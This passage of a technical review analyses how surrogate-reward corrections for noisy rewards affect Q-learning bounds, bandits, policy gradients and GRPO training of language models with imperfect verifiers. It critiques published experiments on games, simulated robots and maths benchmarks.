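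|S| |A| T / (ε² (1 − γ)² det(C)²) × log(|S| |A| T / δ)

This many queries should yield a policy within ε of optimal in every state, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The last step of the proof doesn't support this expression. Each round has two sources of error, the average value of the next state and the average reward. If true rewards are at most 1, next-state values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), and the proof limits the surrogates to M/det(C), where M is the number of reward levels. It then bounds the probability of failure by

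2 |S| |A| T × exp( −m × ε² (1 − γ)² / (2(1 + γ)²) × min{ (1 − γ)², det(C)²/M² } )

To push this below δ, m has to grow in proportion to

1/(ε² (1 − γ)²) × max{ 1/(1 − γ)², M²/det(C)² }

The published bound has 1/det(C)² where this has the maximum. It drops M², which is 289 for the 17 levels in Pendulum. It also drops 1/(1 − γ)², which often matters more. With γ = 0.99 and the example verifier, the maximum is 10,000, whereas 1/det(C)² is 2.0, so the published expression is too small by a factor of about 4,900. One that covers both cases is

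|S| |A| T M² / (ε² (1 − γ)⁴ det(C)²) × log(|S| |A| T / δ)

T includes another factor of 1/(1 − γ), because the rounds must cover enough future rewards. At γ = 0.99, the rewards after round 460 are worth at most 1 in total, so getting within 1 of optimal takes about that many rounds. Some of this dependence is specific to Q-learning. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that Q-learning scales worse with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), than methods that plan with a learned model.

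Wang and colleagues also draw a weaker conclusion, that noise multiplies the required number of samples by at most order 1/det(C)². This still holds after the repair as a comparison of upper bounds, but it often overstates the increase. With γ = 0.99 and two reward levels, noise doesn't raise the repaired maximum until |J| falls below 0.02, because the randomness of the next state dominates. If every action has a fixed outcome, that randomness disappears and the noise in the rewards determines the required number of samples. With many reward levels, the determinant exaggerates that number, as it does the variance.

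None of these expressions is a practical guide to how much data to collect. For a task with 160 state-action pairs (the number of lists in the CartPole experiment), rewards of 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the proof requires about 12 billion queries per pair in every round, while the CartPole agents trained for 10,000 steps.

### Lower bounds from bandit problems

A lower bound, unlike an upper bound, can rule out a better method that needs less data, and one is known for bandit problems. In a bandit problem there are no states, and the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, each with its own unknown average reward. Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, studied agents that see only corrupted rewards but know the error rates of each arm. One motive was privacy. If users' devices randomly flip their feedback with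 agreed probabilities, a website can learn which items people like without learning what any one person answered. The designer then knows the confusion matrix exactly, because the agreed probabilities determine it.

Regret here is the total reward that an agent loses by not always picking the best arm. Gajane and colleagues prove that after T choices, the regret of any algorithm that does reasonably well on all such problems must eventually grow at least as fast as log T times

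sum over the worse arms of Δ / d

Δ is now the gap between an arm's true average reward and the best arm's. The divisor d is the KL divergence between the success rate the agent observes for that arm and the rate it would observe if the arm were as good as the best one. With two arms that succeed 60% and 50% of the time, the minimum regret is about 4.9 log T with clean rewards and about 125 log T at a flip rate of 0.4. The ratio is 25.5, close to 1/J² = 25, so in this problem no algorithm can avoid the 1/J² increase in regret in the long run.

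Gajane and colleagues also give two algorithms that reach the lower bound as T grows. The error rates may differ between arms, and J may be negative but never zero. *Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment* (2023) extends the approach to arms whose success rates change over time, and its upper bound contains the same 1/J².

Surrogate rewards alone don't perform this well. Gajane and colleagues tested a baseline that inverts each observation separately to get a surrogate reward, then passes that reward to a standard bandit algorithm. In their test, one arm succeeded 90% of the time and the other nine 80%, with a flip rate of 0.4 on the best arm and 0.1 on the others. The observed success rates were therefore 58% for the best arm and 74% for the rest. Over 100,000 choices, the baseline had more regret than the two purpose-built algorithms.

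They blame the variance that the baseline ignores. The surrogate rewards for the best arm are −2 and 3, but a standard algorithm treats their average as if each reward lay between 0 and 1, so its confidence intervals are too narrow. The better approach computes a confidence interval for the average observed reward and converts its endpoints to the true scale, which makes the interval 1/|J| times as wide. Q-learning agents that use confidence intervals to explore would presumably need the same adjustment. Theorem 1 avoids the issue by assuming infinitely many visits.

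### Slightly wrong error rates

Wang and colleagues' conclusion describes the guarantees as covering estimated surrogate rewards. The proofs don't cover them, but for two levels the effect of wrong rates is easy to work out. Let hats mark estimates. The surrogate is (observed − ρ̂0)/Ĵ, and the observed reward averages ρ0 + J × r, so

average surrogate = (J/Ĵ) × r + (ρ0 − ρ̂0)/Ĵ

If the designer estimates the example verifier's rates of 0.1 and 0.2 as 0.2 and 0.3, Ĵ is 0.5. The slope is then 1.4 and the offset is −0.2, so the corrected reward averages 1.2 for a correct answer and −0.2 for a wrong one. In general, the average is off by (ρ0 − ρ̂0)/Ĵ for wrong answers and (ρ̂1 − ρ1)/Ĵ for correct ones, so the same error in the rates causes a larger error in the reward when Ĵ is small.

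As long as the estimates stay fixed, the proof of Theorem 1 still works with these averages in place of the true rewards. The averages are again a shifted and rescaled version of the true rewards, so the agent still learns an optimal policy if Ĵ has the right sign and every episode has the same length.

In the maze that gives a reward of 0 per step and 1 at the exit, with γ = 0.99, this shift can change the best policy. If the designer has ρ1 exactly right but estimates ρ0 as 0.09 instead of 0.1, reaching the exit still averages 1, but every other step averages 0.01/0.71, or about 0.014. Wandering forever then has a discounted return of about 1.4, so the best policy for these rewards is never to leave. Leaving remains the best policy only if ρ̂0 is too low by less than about 0.007. Measuring ρ0 that precisely, at two standard errors, takes about 7,200 steps with a known true reward of 0.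 Overestimating ρ0 is harmless in this maze because it makes the average reward for wandering negative.

A general bound limits how much the agent can lose. If the average surrogate is within b of the true reward for every state and action, the value of any policy is off by at most b + γb + γ²b + …, which is b/(1 − γ). The policy that looks best may be that much worse than it looks, and the truly best policy may be that much better than it looks. The learned policy therefore falls short of the best one by at most

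2b / (1 − γ)

In the maze, b is 0.014 and the bound on the loss is 2.8. The agent loses 1, which is all it could have earned. In other tasks the bound is far above the actual loss. With the estimates of 0.2 and 0.3, b is 0.2 and the bound is 40, but the actual loss is zero if the task never ends.

With more levels, the average surrogates are C Ĉ⁻¹ R, and errors in the estimate can change their order, though a rough estimate may still preserve it. The earlier three-level sensor reads a true 2 as 0 with probability 0.6. If the designer estimates that probability as p̂, a true 2 averages 0.4 × 2/(1 − p̂), which exceeds 1 for any p̂ above 0.2. An estimate of 0.3 is half the true value but still puts the three rewards in the right order.

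### Estimates that improve during training

Q-learning on the estimated surrogate rewards converges to Q* if the estimated matrix converges to C and its determinant stays away from zero. This follows from a later version of the lemma, published by Singh and colleagues in 2000 and used in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019). That version lets the average of F exceed its limit by an extra term c, as long as c shrinks to zero with probability 1. For surrogate rewards, c is the bias b at the current step, which shrinks to zero under these conditions.

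Majority voting can meet these conditions only if the true rewards are deterministic, each true level is read correctly more often than it is misread as any other level, the agent tries every state-action pair infinitely often, and the lists of observed rewards grow without limit. Every vote is then eventually right, and the counted error rates converge to the real ones. Wang and colleagues cap the length of the lists, so some bias remains however long training lasts. At a flip rate of 0.45, lists of 25 rewards give an estimate of about 0.41, and the surrogate rewards then average about 0.78 for a true 1 and 0.22 for a true 0. Error rates measured once on a labelled sample also keep their initial error.

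In that narrow setting, policy changes during training do no harm, because the policy affects how fast each list fills up but not the mix of readings in it. When one list covers several states, as with CartPole's cells or the 32-frame groups in Atari games, the policy also influences which states contribute to the list. A new policy can then change the estimated matrix, which changes the surrogate rewards, which changes the policy again. Language models have a similar loop, because errors by the second verifier distort the estimate of ρ1 more when the model is rarely right.

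None of the papers by Wang et al., Cai et al., and El Mansouri et al. proves that this loop converges. A proof would probably require the estimate to adjust much faster than the policy, and to have little bias under every policy the agent adopts during training.

### Neural networks

Theorem 1 assumes a table in which changing one entry doesn't affect the others. An update to a neural network changes its estimates for many states at once, and Q-learning with a network can diverge even on clean rewards. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Wang and colleagues' experiments with DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), DDPG and PPO. The reward enters DQN's standard update linearly, so a surrogate reward produces the same average update as the true reward would, but this doesn't guarantee convergence.

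DQN also reuses old rewards, which conflicts with the need for fresh errors. In the CartPole experiments, its replay memory held 50,000 steps and training lasted 10,000, so the agent never discarded a reward. A stored reward has the same error every time the agent samples it, and the network can fit those particular errors.

### Policy gradients

The reward is only a multiplier in a policy-gradient update, so replacing it with an unbiased surrogate leaves the average update unchanged, provided that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the response is correct. Cai and colleagues' unbiasedness theorem makes this assumption. It also requires exact error rates and applies only before the algorithm normalises rewards within a group, clips the updates or adds a KL penalty.

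Subtracting the group average is harmless because it only rescales the average update. Cai and colleagues show that the scaling factor is 1 − 1/K for a group of K responses, which is 7/8 for the groups of eight in their experiments.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a larger effect, because the standard deviation is computed from the same noisy rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that for a single prompt, noise multiplies GRPO's average gradient by J × σ/σ̃, where σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and observed rewards. For the example verifier, this factor is 0.70 on a prompt that the model gets right half the time, 0.36 at 95% accuracy, and 0.45 at 5% accuracy. The average update for each prompt still points in the right direction, but the total update gives less weight to very easy and very hard prompts than clean training would. Surrogate rewards don't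 help, because the division cancels their correction.

Clipping causes a subtler bias. Once a response has become, say, 20% more likely than it was when the model wrote it, a clipped algorithm stops raising its probability but can still lower it. With clean rewards, a correct answer past that limit gets no further update. With surrogate rewards and no baseline, the algorithm ignores the reward of 1.29 when the verifier accepts the answer but acts on the reward of −0.14 when the verifier rejects it, so on average the correct answer becomes slightly less likely. Cai and colleagues expect clipping to be rare when updates are small.

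The KL penalty doesn't involve the reward, so it needs no correction, but its strength relative to the reward depends on the estimated rates. With a slope of 1.4, a penalty coefficient of β has the effect of β/1.4.

El Mansouri and colleagues analyse estimated rates for this one-step setting. Subtracting the group average removes the offset, so only the slope J/Ĵ is left. Their Theorem 5.5 turns it into a lower bound on how much each update improves the true accuracy. In the version without division by the standard deviation, a slope of 1.4 means that a real gain of 10 percentage points looks like 14. They also prove that Ĵ is within a fraction δ of J, with probability at least 1 − η, if the designer has labelled at least

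2 log(4/η) / (δ² J²)

correct answers and as many wrong ones. For J = 0.7, an error of 10% and 95% confidence, that is about 1,800 of each. They used 747 of each for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which guarantees errors of at most 23.5% and 18.4% for their two reward models. These figures cover only sampling error. To get the wrong answers, they altered numbers in correct ones, and a reward model may judge such answers differently from a language model's own mistakes.

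Some guarantees hold even without correction. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO with a KL penalty stays above the reference model's accuracy whenever J is positive, but settles at a strictly lower accuracy than it would with clean rewards. For a reference model that is right 20% of the time and a β of 0.5, their formula gives about 84% with the example verifier and almost 100% with clean rewards. Both figures are higher than for the plain objective because dividing by the standard deviation increases the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. With the β of 0.001 that Cai and colleagues use, the difference between noisy and clean rewards is negligible.

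The model of Rad and colleagues, which has no penalty, predicts that wrong answers die out whenever J is positive. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this prediction on three model families, using verifiers whose false positives were natural rather than injected. Wrong answers that the verifier accepted didn't become more common in any family, which is consistent with the theory for a positive J. Their share fell in one family and stayed flat in the other two, even when training ran twice as long.

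## What did the experiments on games and control tasks show?

In the original tests, correcting the rewards helped most when the noise was heavy enough to reward the wrong behaviour. With lighter noise, the gains were smaller and less consistent. In a larger comparison published in 2025, surrogate rewards did worse than no correction on two of four simulated robots.

### How the original tests worked

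Wang and colleagues used CartPole, Pendulum and seven Atari games. They built each confusion matrix by mixing the identity matrix I with a noise matrix N:

C = (1 − ω) I + ω N

The noise weight ω ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The symmetric version of N swaps each reward level with its mirror image, the "rand-one" version turns each level into one other level picked at random, and the "rand-all" version spreads each level over all levels in random proportions.

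The experiments compared agents trained on the noisy rewards with agents trained on surrogate rewards, computed from either the true confusion matrix or an estimated one. Most results are averages of three training runs, though some CartPole curves average ten. The score tables don't report any measure of spread, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one kind of reward works better than another.

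The results with an estimated matrix matter most for practical use. Reviewers of the paper pointed out that correcting rewards is easy once the matrix is known, and considered the estimator's requirements quite restrictive.

### CartPole

The table gives average scores over the last 30 episodes, where the maximum score is 200. SARSA is similar to Q-learning, and dueling DQN is a variant of DQN. The cross-entropy method (CEM) tries many policies and keeps those with the highest total reward per episode.

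| Algorithm | Noisy, ω = 0.3 | True matrix, ω = 0.3 | Estimated matrix, ω = 0.3 | Noisy, ω = 0.7 | True matrix, ω = 0.7 | Estimated matrix, ω = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 134.9 | 149.3 | 161.1 | 56.6 | 177.6 | 172.1 |
| CEM | 28.8 | 85.9 | 82.2 | 19.2 | 87.1 | 83.0 |
| SARSA | 144.4 | 152.4 | 159.6 | 12.6 | 151.4 | 174.4 |
| DQN | 173.4 | 175.3 | 186.7 | 17.2 | 185.8 | 189.3 |
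| Dueling DQN | 168.6 | 198.7 | 200.0 | 11.8 | 195.2 | 191.3 |

At ω = 0.7 the average observed reward per step is negative, so the uncorrected agents learn to drop the pole. The correction reverses this for all five algorithms, and the gains are far too large to be due to chance. At ω = 0.1 the correction makes little difference, and Q-learning and dueling DQN scored slightly lower with the true confusion matrix than with no correction.

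CEM gains a lot from surrogate rewards at ω = 0.3, even though balancing still earns a positive noisy reward on average. This is probably because CEM compares episode totals. Each step adds an average of 0.4 to the total with noisy rewards (standard deviation 0.92) and 1 with surrogate rewards (standard deviation 1.31). The surrogate total therefore separates long episodes from short ones more reliably, although each individual reward is noisier.

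CartPole is an easy test of the correction because every true reward is +1. An agent that ignored the sensor and counted each step as +1 would have the correct reward every time.

Chen and colleagues repeated the CartPole test with DQN, 50 runs per setting and a 500-step version of the task. Their results at lighter noise were mixed:

| Share of rewards changed | No correction | True matrix | Estimated matrix |
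|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 394 | 264 | 340 |
| 20% | 313 | 382 | 364 |
| 30% | 278 | 352 | 324 |
| 40% | 252 | 228 | 252 |

The standard errors range from 11 to 28, so the loss at 10% is unlikely to be chance. The average observed reward is positive in all four rows, so this rerun doesn't test the original paper's most striking result, the rescue at 70%.

Peer rewards, which don't require knowing the error rates, also worked at rates from 0.1 to 0.4. In *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (2020), their average CartPole scores over ten runs were between 170 and 199. The experiment subtracted only 20% of each random reward. This left 80% of the average observed reward, enough to give the agent a reason to keep the pole balanced.

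### Pendulum

For Pendulum, Wang and colleagues trained DDPG with rand-one noise, and NAF (a version of Q-learning for continuous actions) with rand-all noise. The reported scores appear to be average rewards per step, where 0 is perfect.

With the true confusion matrix, DDPG gained little at light noise, rising from −1.03 to −0.87 at ω = 0.1. NAF rose from −4.48 to −0.89 at ω = 0.1 and from −4.52 to −1.15 at ω = 0.3. With the estimated matrix, NAF scored −1.13 and −1.36 at the same noise levels.

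The gain for NAF at ω = 0.1 is surprisingly large. Noise that light shrinks the gaps between reward levels by roughly a tenth and almost always keeps the levels in order. All Pendulum episodes also have the same length, so the best policy should barely change. One or two failed runs out of three could explain a single score near −4.5, but the same thing happened at ω = 0.3.

Reward scale may also explain some of NAF's gain. Chen and colleagues report that the original method multiplies the surrogate rewards by an extra setting, with values supplied for CartPole and Pendulum. If this scaling made the corrected rewards easier to learn from, some of the gain did not come from removing bias.

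In Chen and colleagues' own Pendulum test, the correction made little difference at first and then did harm. These are total rewards per episode for DDPG:

| Noise weight | No correction | True matrix | Estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −157 | −147 | −154 |
| 0.5 | −166 | −188 | −168 |
| 0.7 | −323 | −291 | −348 |
| 0.9 | −786 | −1,192 | −943 |

The loss at a noise rate of 0.9 is consistent with the variance problem. If the errors are spread evenly over the 16 wrong reward levels, the correction multiplies the gaps between levels by about 23, so the surrogate rewards span a range of about 366 instead of 16 before any rescaling.

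### The headline Atari gains

Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that correcting rewards with the estimated confusion matrix raised PPO's average score on five Atari games by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. These percentages are calculated from scores summed over the five games, so games with large scores count for more.

The gain at 10%, calculated from the published scores, is 82.2%, not 84.6%. The 80.8% figure is correct, and the other percentages in the table are correct to within 0.1 points. The next table shows the change for each game relative to training on noisy rewards.

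| Game | True matrix, ω = 0.1 | Estimated matrix, ω = 0.1 | True matrix, ω = 0.3 | Estimated matrix, ω = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | −5% | +55% | +210% | +187% |
| Carnival | +220% | +345% | +359% | +345% |
| Phoenix | +65% | +23% | +60% | 0% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | +49% | +34% | +33% | +43% |
| Seaquest | +90% | +175% | +78% | −36% |
| Sum of scores | +70% | +82% | +120% | +81% |
| Sum without Carnival | +50% | +46% | +73% | +29% |

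With an estimated matrix, Carnival alone accounts for half of the total gain at ω = 0.1 and 70% at ω = 0.3. Without it, the headline figures would be 46% and 29%. In Seaquest at ω = 0.3, the estimated matrix lowered the score from 408.7 to 262.4, while the true matrix raised it to 727.8. This suggests that errors in the estimate caused the drop, though three runs are too few to be sure.

Carnival, a shooting gallery game, may benefit so much from the correction because its episodes end when the agent runs out of bullets. False positives give the agent reward for frames in which it hits nothing, so it can earn more observed reward by holding its fire to prolong the game.

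At ω = 0.7, the gains are 757% with the true matrix and 649% with the estimated one. If the noise flips rewards of 0 and 1 symmetrically, J is −0.4 and the uncorrected agents earn more for frames without points. Their Seaquest score was 0. The five scores with the true matrix add up to 12,806, close to the 12,258 at ω = 0.3. The theory predicts this similarity because J has the same size at both noise levels and differs only in sign.

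The results with the estimated matrix are harder to explain at ω = 0.7. With symmetric flips, majority voting should reverse the goal, yet the scores add up to 11,185. The score table doesn't list the type of noise behind each result, so the noise may have been a kind that voting can handle.

The Atari table also has no scores for agents trained on true rewards, so it shows how much the correction helped but not how much performance was still lost to noise. The paper does plot true-reward curves for Pong, which is not in the table. In that game, PPO with surrogate rewards reached the optimal policy at noise weights from 0.6 to 0.9.

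### Does noise help agents explore?

In some CartPole runs with light noise, agents learned faster from surrogate rewards than from true ones. Wang and colleagues conjecture that adding noise and then removing its bias makes the agent explore more. They suggest that this may also be why agents sometimes did better with estimated confusion matrices than with true ones.

Chance could easily explain the second observation. Across the paper's CartPole, Pendulum and Atari tables, using the estimated matrix gave a higher score than using the true one in 14 of 34 comparisons, a lower score in 19 and the same score in one. Each score comes from so few runs that two equally good methods could produce these results.

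The better evidence that noise itself can help comes mainly from one task. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, uncorrected PPO scored 2,123 with clean rewards and about 2,700 with light noise. Zero-mean Gaussian noise had the same effect, so the gain can't come from a bias that rewards the robot for staying upright. The other three robots showed no consistent benefit. On HalfCheetah, PPO's average rose from 2,621 with clean rewards to 3,097 with light Gaussian noise, with a standard error of about 250, but fell to between 2,391 and 2,535 with light confusion-matrix noise. On Walker2d and Reacher, light noise of every kind lowered the average score.

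Even in Hopper, exploration is only one possible explanation. With clean rewards, the reward predictor of Romoff and colleagues scored 2,689, and a version of Chen and colleagues' method scored 2,754. Errors in the predicted rewards may have acted as a kind of noise, or something else may have limited plain PPO's score. Neither paper reports a direct measure of exploration.

### Simulated robots

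The largest comparison, by Chen and colleagues, used four robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They divided the reward range into 6, 10 or 16 intervals and set the noise weight to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, which gives 48 settings across the four tasks. Each score is the average of 50 runs of two million steps each.

The distributional reward critic had the best score or came within 5% of it in 44 of the 48 settings. A second version of the critic, which also has to estimate the reward range and number of intervals, did so in 44 as well. The best baseline, Romoff and colleagues' reward predictor, reached that level in 11 settings, and surrogate rewards with the true confusion matrix reached it in 7, all in Hopper.

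The next table averages the scores in Chen and colleagues' appendix over the 12 settings for each task. Higher scores are better, including for Reacher, where they are negative.

| Task | PPO without correction | Surrogates, true matrix | Distributional reward critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,188 | 2,542 | 2,677 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,282 | 1,061 | 2,127 |
| Walker2d | 1,589 | 1,173 | 2,059 |
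| Reacher | −41.9 | −21.0 | −7.8 |

PPO with surrogate rewards did worse than uncorrected PPO in all 12 Walker2d settings and in 8 of the 12 HalfCheetah settings. The agents used the exact confusion matrix, so estimation errors can't have caused this.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that the surrogate, unlike their network, can't use the state and action to filter out noise. The other is that the best value for the scaling setting depends on the task and the noise, and a designer can't tune it without seeing true rewards, so the team fixed it at 1 for all four robots.

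The first reason explains why the critic does better than the surrogate rewards, but not why the surrogate rewards do worse than plain PPO, which doesn't filter the rewards either. Their size could explain that, because surrogate rewards get larger as the noise increases.

The scores also suggest that rounding is a third reason. The noise in these tests keeps a reward's position within its interval, but a standard surrogate gives every reward in an interval the same value, so an agent with six intervals can't detect small improvements in speed. At ω = 0.1, HalfCheetah agents with surrogates scored 1,645 with 6 intervals, 2,196 with 10 and 2,379 with 16. Uncorrected PPO scored 2,535, 2,522 and 2,391, so the noise was no easier to handle with more intervals. Surrogate scores also improved with more intervals on Walker2d and Reacher.

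The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the surrogates ran at only one scale and always used the same intervals as the noise. It also provides little evidence about rewards of 0 and 1, which need no rounding. It doesn't test estimated matrices on the robots, because Chen and colleagues considered the states and actions too complex for the original estimator.

The choice of noise favoured the critic, because Chen and colleagues generated it from the model the critic assumes. The first version of the critic was also given the intervals. But the second version also did well with noise from outside that model. On Gaussian noise and two kinds of random replacement, it won or tied in 10 of 12 comparisons, while the reward predictor did so in 7.

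The critic can fail when it uses too few intervals. On HalfCheetah with a noise weight of ω = 0.7, it scored −3 with 6 intervals and 2,250 with 16. When the errors are spread over only a few wrong intervals, one of them can easily become more common than the true interval, and the critic then predicts the wrong one.

The critic's performance also depends heavily on the loss function. When ordinary cross-entropy replaced the version that weights distant errors more, the critic's average HalfCheetah score dropped from 2,127 to 852, below that of uncorrected PPO. Computing time is less of a problem. A run took 30 minutes with the critic, 28 with surrogates and 26 with plain PPO.

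## How is the correction used when language models are trained with imperfect verifiers?

Most of this work trains language models with GRPO, which rescales rewards and thereby cancels the correction when each reward is either 0 or 1. Cai et al. and El Mansouri et al. each modified GRPO so that the correction has an effect, and both report higher accuracy. But their corrected updates are very similar to ordinary updates on the raw rewards, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing the error rates.

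### Why GRPO cancels the correction

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation. For each prompt, the model writes a group of K responses and the verifier gives each one a reward. GRPO then computes a group-normalised advantage for every response:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The update makes every token of a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Older algorithms such as PPO train a separate network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Most versions also clip large changes in probability and subtract a KL penalty.

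The surrogate reward is (observed − ρ0)/J. Subtracting ρ0 from every reward lowers the group average by the same amount, so each response's distance from the average stays the same. Dividing by a positive J scales those distances and the standard deviation by the same factor, so their ratio, the advantage, doesn't change.

Suppose the example verifier (ρ0 = 0.1, ρ1 = 0.2) accepts three responses out of eight.

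| | Accepted | Rejected | Group average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.484 |
| Surrogate reward | 1.286 | −0.143 | 0.393 | 0.692 |
| Advantage from observed rewards | 1.29 | −0.77 | | |
| Advantage from surrogate rewards | 1.29 | −0.77 | | |

In practice, the two can differ slightly, because GRPO adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Normalisation also preserves the sign of J. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that if the designer knows J is negative, the correction still reverses every advantage.

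With three or more reward levels, the correction usually does more than shift and rescale the rewards, so GRPO doesn't cancel it. For the earlier three-level sensor, the correction replaces readings of 0, 1 and 2 with surrogate rewards of 0, 1 and 5, which give different advantages from the raw readings.

### Two ways to keep the correction

Cai and colleagues don't divide by the group's standard deviation. Their backward correction gives each response the coefficient

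(surrogate − average surrogate of the other responses) / s

and uses it in place of GRPO's advantage. The scale s is fixed or changes slowly during training. They leave the response itself out of the average so that the baseline doesn't depend on it, which avoids the factor of 1 − 1/K that an ordinary group average introduces. The clipping and the KL penalty stay as they were.

El Mansouri and colleagues subtract the ordinary group average and divide by a scale M, which can differ between prompts. Setting M to 1 gives a corrected version of Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant by Liu and colleagues that omits the standard deviation. With exact error rates, its average update equals the one from clean rewards. To reproduce standard GRPO, M must be the standard deviation of the true rewards, which the designer can't observe.

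They estimate it by subtracting the variance that the verifier's errors add from the variance of the surrogates. If m is the group's average surrogate, the estimate is

Z = variance of surrogates − [ m ρ1(1 − ρ1) + (1 − m) ρ0(1 − ρ0) ] / J²

and M is the square root of Z. In the group with three accepted responses, Z is 0.31 and M is 0.55. The advantages are 1.61 and −0.97, about a quarter larger than GRPO's.

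Z is unbiased, but it is unreliable in small groups and can be negative. With the example verifier, Z is negative when the verifier accepts seven responses out of eight, which happens in a third of groups if the model always answers correctly. El Mansouri and colleagues replace a negative Z with a small positive floor. With a floor of 0.01, the one rejected answer in such a group would get an advantage of −12.5, compared with −2.6 in ordinary GRPO. Their experiments use groups of five, and with one of their reward models, Z would be negative whenever that reward model accepts four of the five responses.

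### Forward correction

Forward correction multiplies each response's contribution to the update by a weight that depends on the verdict:

- rejected response: ρ1 − 1
- accepted response: ρ1

The example verifier gives rejected answers a weight of −0.8 and accepted answers a weight of 0.2. It rejects 20% of correct answers, so their average weight is 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. It rejects 90% of wrong answers, so their average weight is 0.9 × (−0.8) + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.7. In general, the average weight is 0 for correct answers and −J for wrong ones.

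On average, then, forward correction pushes wrong answers down by J and doesn't push correct ones either way. This raises accuracy because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, so correct answers become more likely as wrong ones become less likely. Pushing every response up equally has no effect on average, so pushing wrong answers down by J is equivalent to pushing correct ones up by J. The average update is therefore J times the clean policy gradient. Cai and colleagues prove this for a basic policy gradient, before clipping and the KL penalty are added.

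The method needs only the false-negative rate, ρ1, because the false-positive rate, ρ0, affects the length of the average update but not its direction. This suits rule-based verifiers, whose errors are mostly false negatives. A designer can estimate ρ1 by rechecking some of the rejected answers.

The same argument implies that the direction doesn't depend on ρ1 either. Each weight equals the observed reward minus (1 − ρ1), so forward correction is an ordinary update on raw rewards with a fixed baseline, and any other fixed baseline would give the same average update. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that ρ1 still matters in practice, because real batches are finite and the algorithm clips its updates.

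A baseline of 1 − ρ1 can make the updates noisy. When the model is right 20% of the time, the example verifier accepts 24% of its answers, far below the baseline of 0.8. The mean squared weight is then 0.50, compared with 0.18 when the baseline is the average observed reward. When the model is right 90% of the time, the two figures are almost the same. Forward correction avoids dividing by J, but its updates may still be noisy early in training.

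### What is left of the correction?

In Cai and colleagues' backward correction, the coefficient before scaling is

surrogate − average surrogate of the others = (observed − average observed of the others) / Ĵ

where Ĵ is the estimate of J. The estimate of ρ0 cancels in the subtraction. Backward correction therefore multiplies the update on raw rewards by 1/Ĵ and changes nothing else about it. If the designer sets the scale s from the typical spread of the surrogates, 1/Ĵ cancels as well.

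The next table gives the coefficients for the group with three accepted responses, with a scale of 1 where the method leaves it open.

| Method | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with raw or surrogate rewards | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| Raw rewards minus the average of the others | 0.71 | −0.43 |
| Backward correction | 1.02 | −0.61 |
| Surrogates with the estimated true standard deviation | 1.61 | −0.97 |
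| Forward correction | 0.20 | −0.80 |

In every row except the last, the two coefficients have the same ratio, 5 to −3, so these methods differ only in how much weight they give this group. Forward correction, in the last row, doesn't compare responses within the group. If the verifier rejects all eight responses, forward correction makes them all less likely, while every other method in the table leaves the model unchanged.

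Multiplying the update by 1/Ĵ can help by making the reward count for more relative to the KL penalty. At J = 0.7, this is equivalent to reducing El Mansouri and colleagues' penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.007, and Cai and colleagues' from 0.001 to 0.0007. With plain gradient steps, the multiplication would also have the same effect as a higher learning rate. But both teams train with AdamW, which divides each parameter's average gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size, so a constant factor has almost no effect on the step.

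Gains over ordinary GRPO could also come from dropping the division by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.33 when one verdict differs from the other seven and 0.5 when the verdicts split evenly. Dividing by it therefore increases the weight of the first group relative to the second by a factor of 1.5.

Cai and colleagues compare their corrected methods with ordinary GRPO. The corrected runs both correct the rewards and drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and the main experiments don't include a run that drops the division but keeps the raw rewards. Most of El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments use Dr. GRPO with and without correction. Neither version divides by the standard deviation, so dropping the division can't explain the gains there. But their comparisons don't include a run that keeps the raw rewards and multiplies them by a constant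 or lowers the penalty.

### Results from Cai and colleagues

Cai and colleagues trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, for one pass through a set of maths problems called DeepScaleR. They then tested the models on six maths benchmarks.

In the synthetic experiments, they flipped clean rewards at rates of ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2. They report that both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training on clean rewards. They also tested whether a 3-billion-parameter Llama model kept its general knowledge. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% before training to 43.9% after uncorrected noisy training. It scored 73.8% with backward correction and 74.2% with forward correction.

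A 30-point drop is hard to explain with biased rewards. At J = 0.7, the noise shortens the average update but doesn't change its direction on any prompt. Noisier updates could damage a model, but backward correction doesn't reduce the noise relative to the signal. The uncorrected run may have become unstable for another reason, in which case leaving out the standard deviation might have prevented the damage.

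The real-noise experiments used a rule-based verifier whose errors were not controlled. The table gives average accuracy over the six benchmarks, in per cent. "Rechecking" means TinyV, the small language-model verifier, reviewed a sample of the rejected answers and could overturn the rejections.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based rewards | Language-model judge | Rechecking alone | Rechecking and forward correction |
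|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

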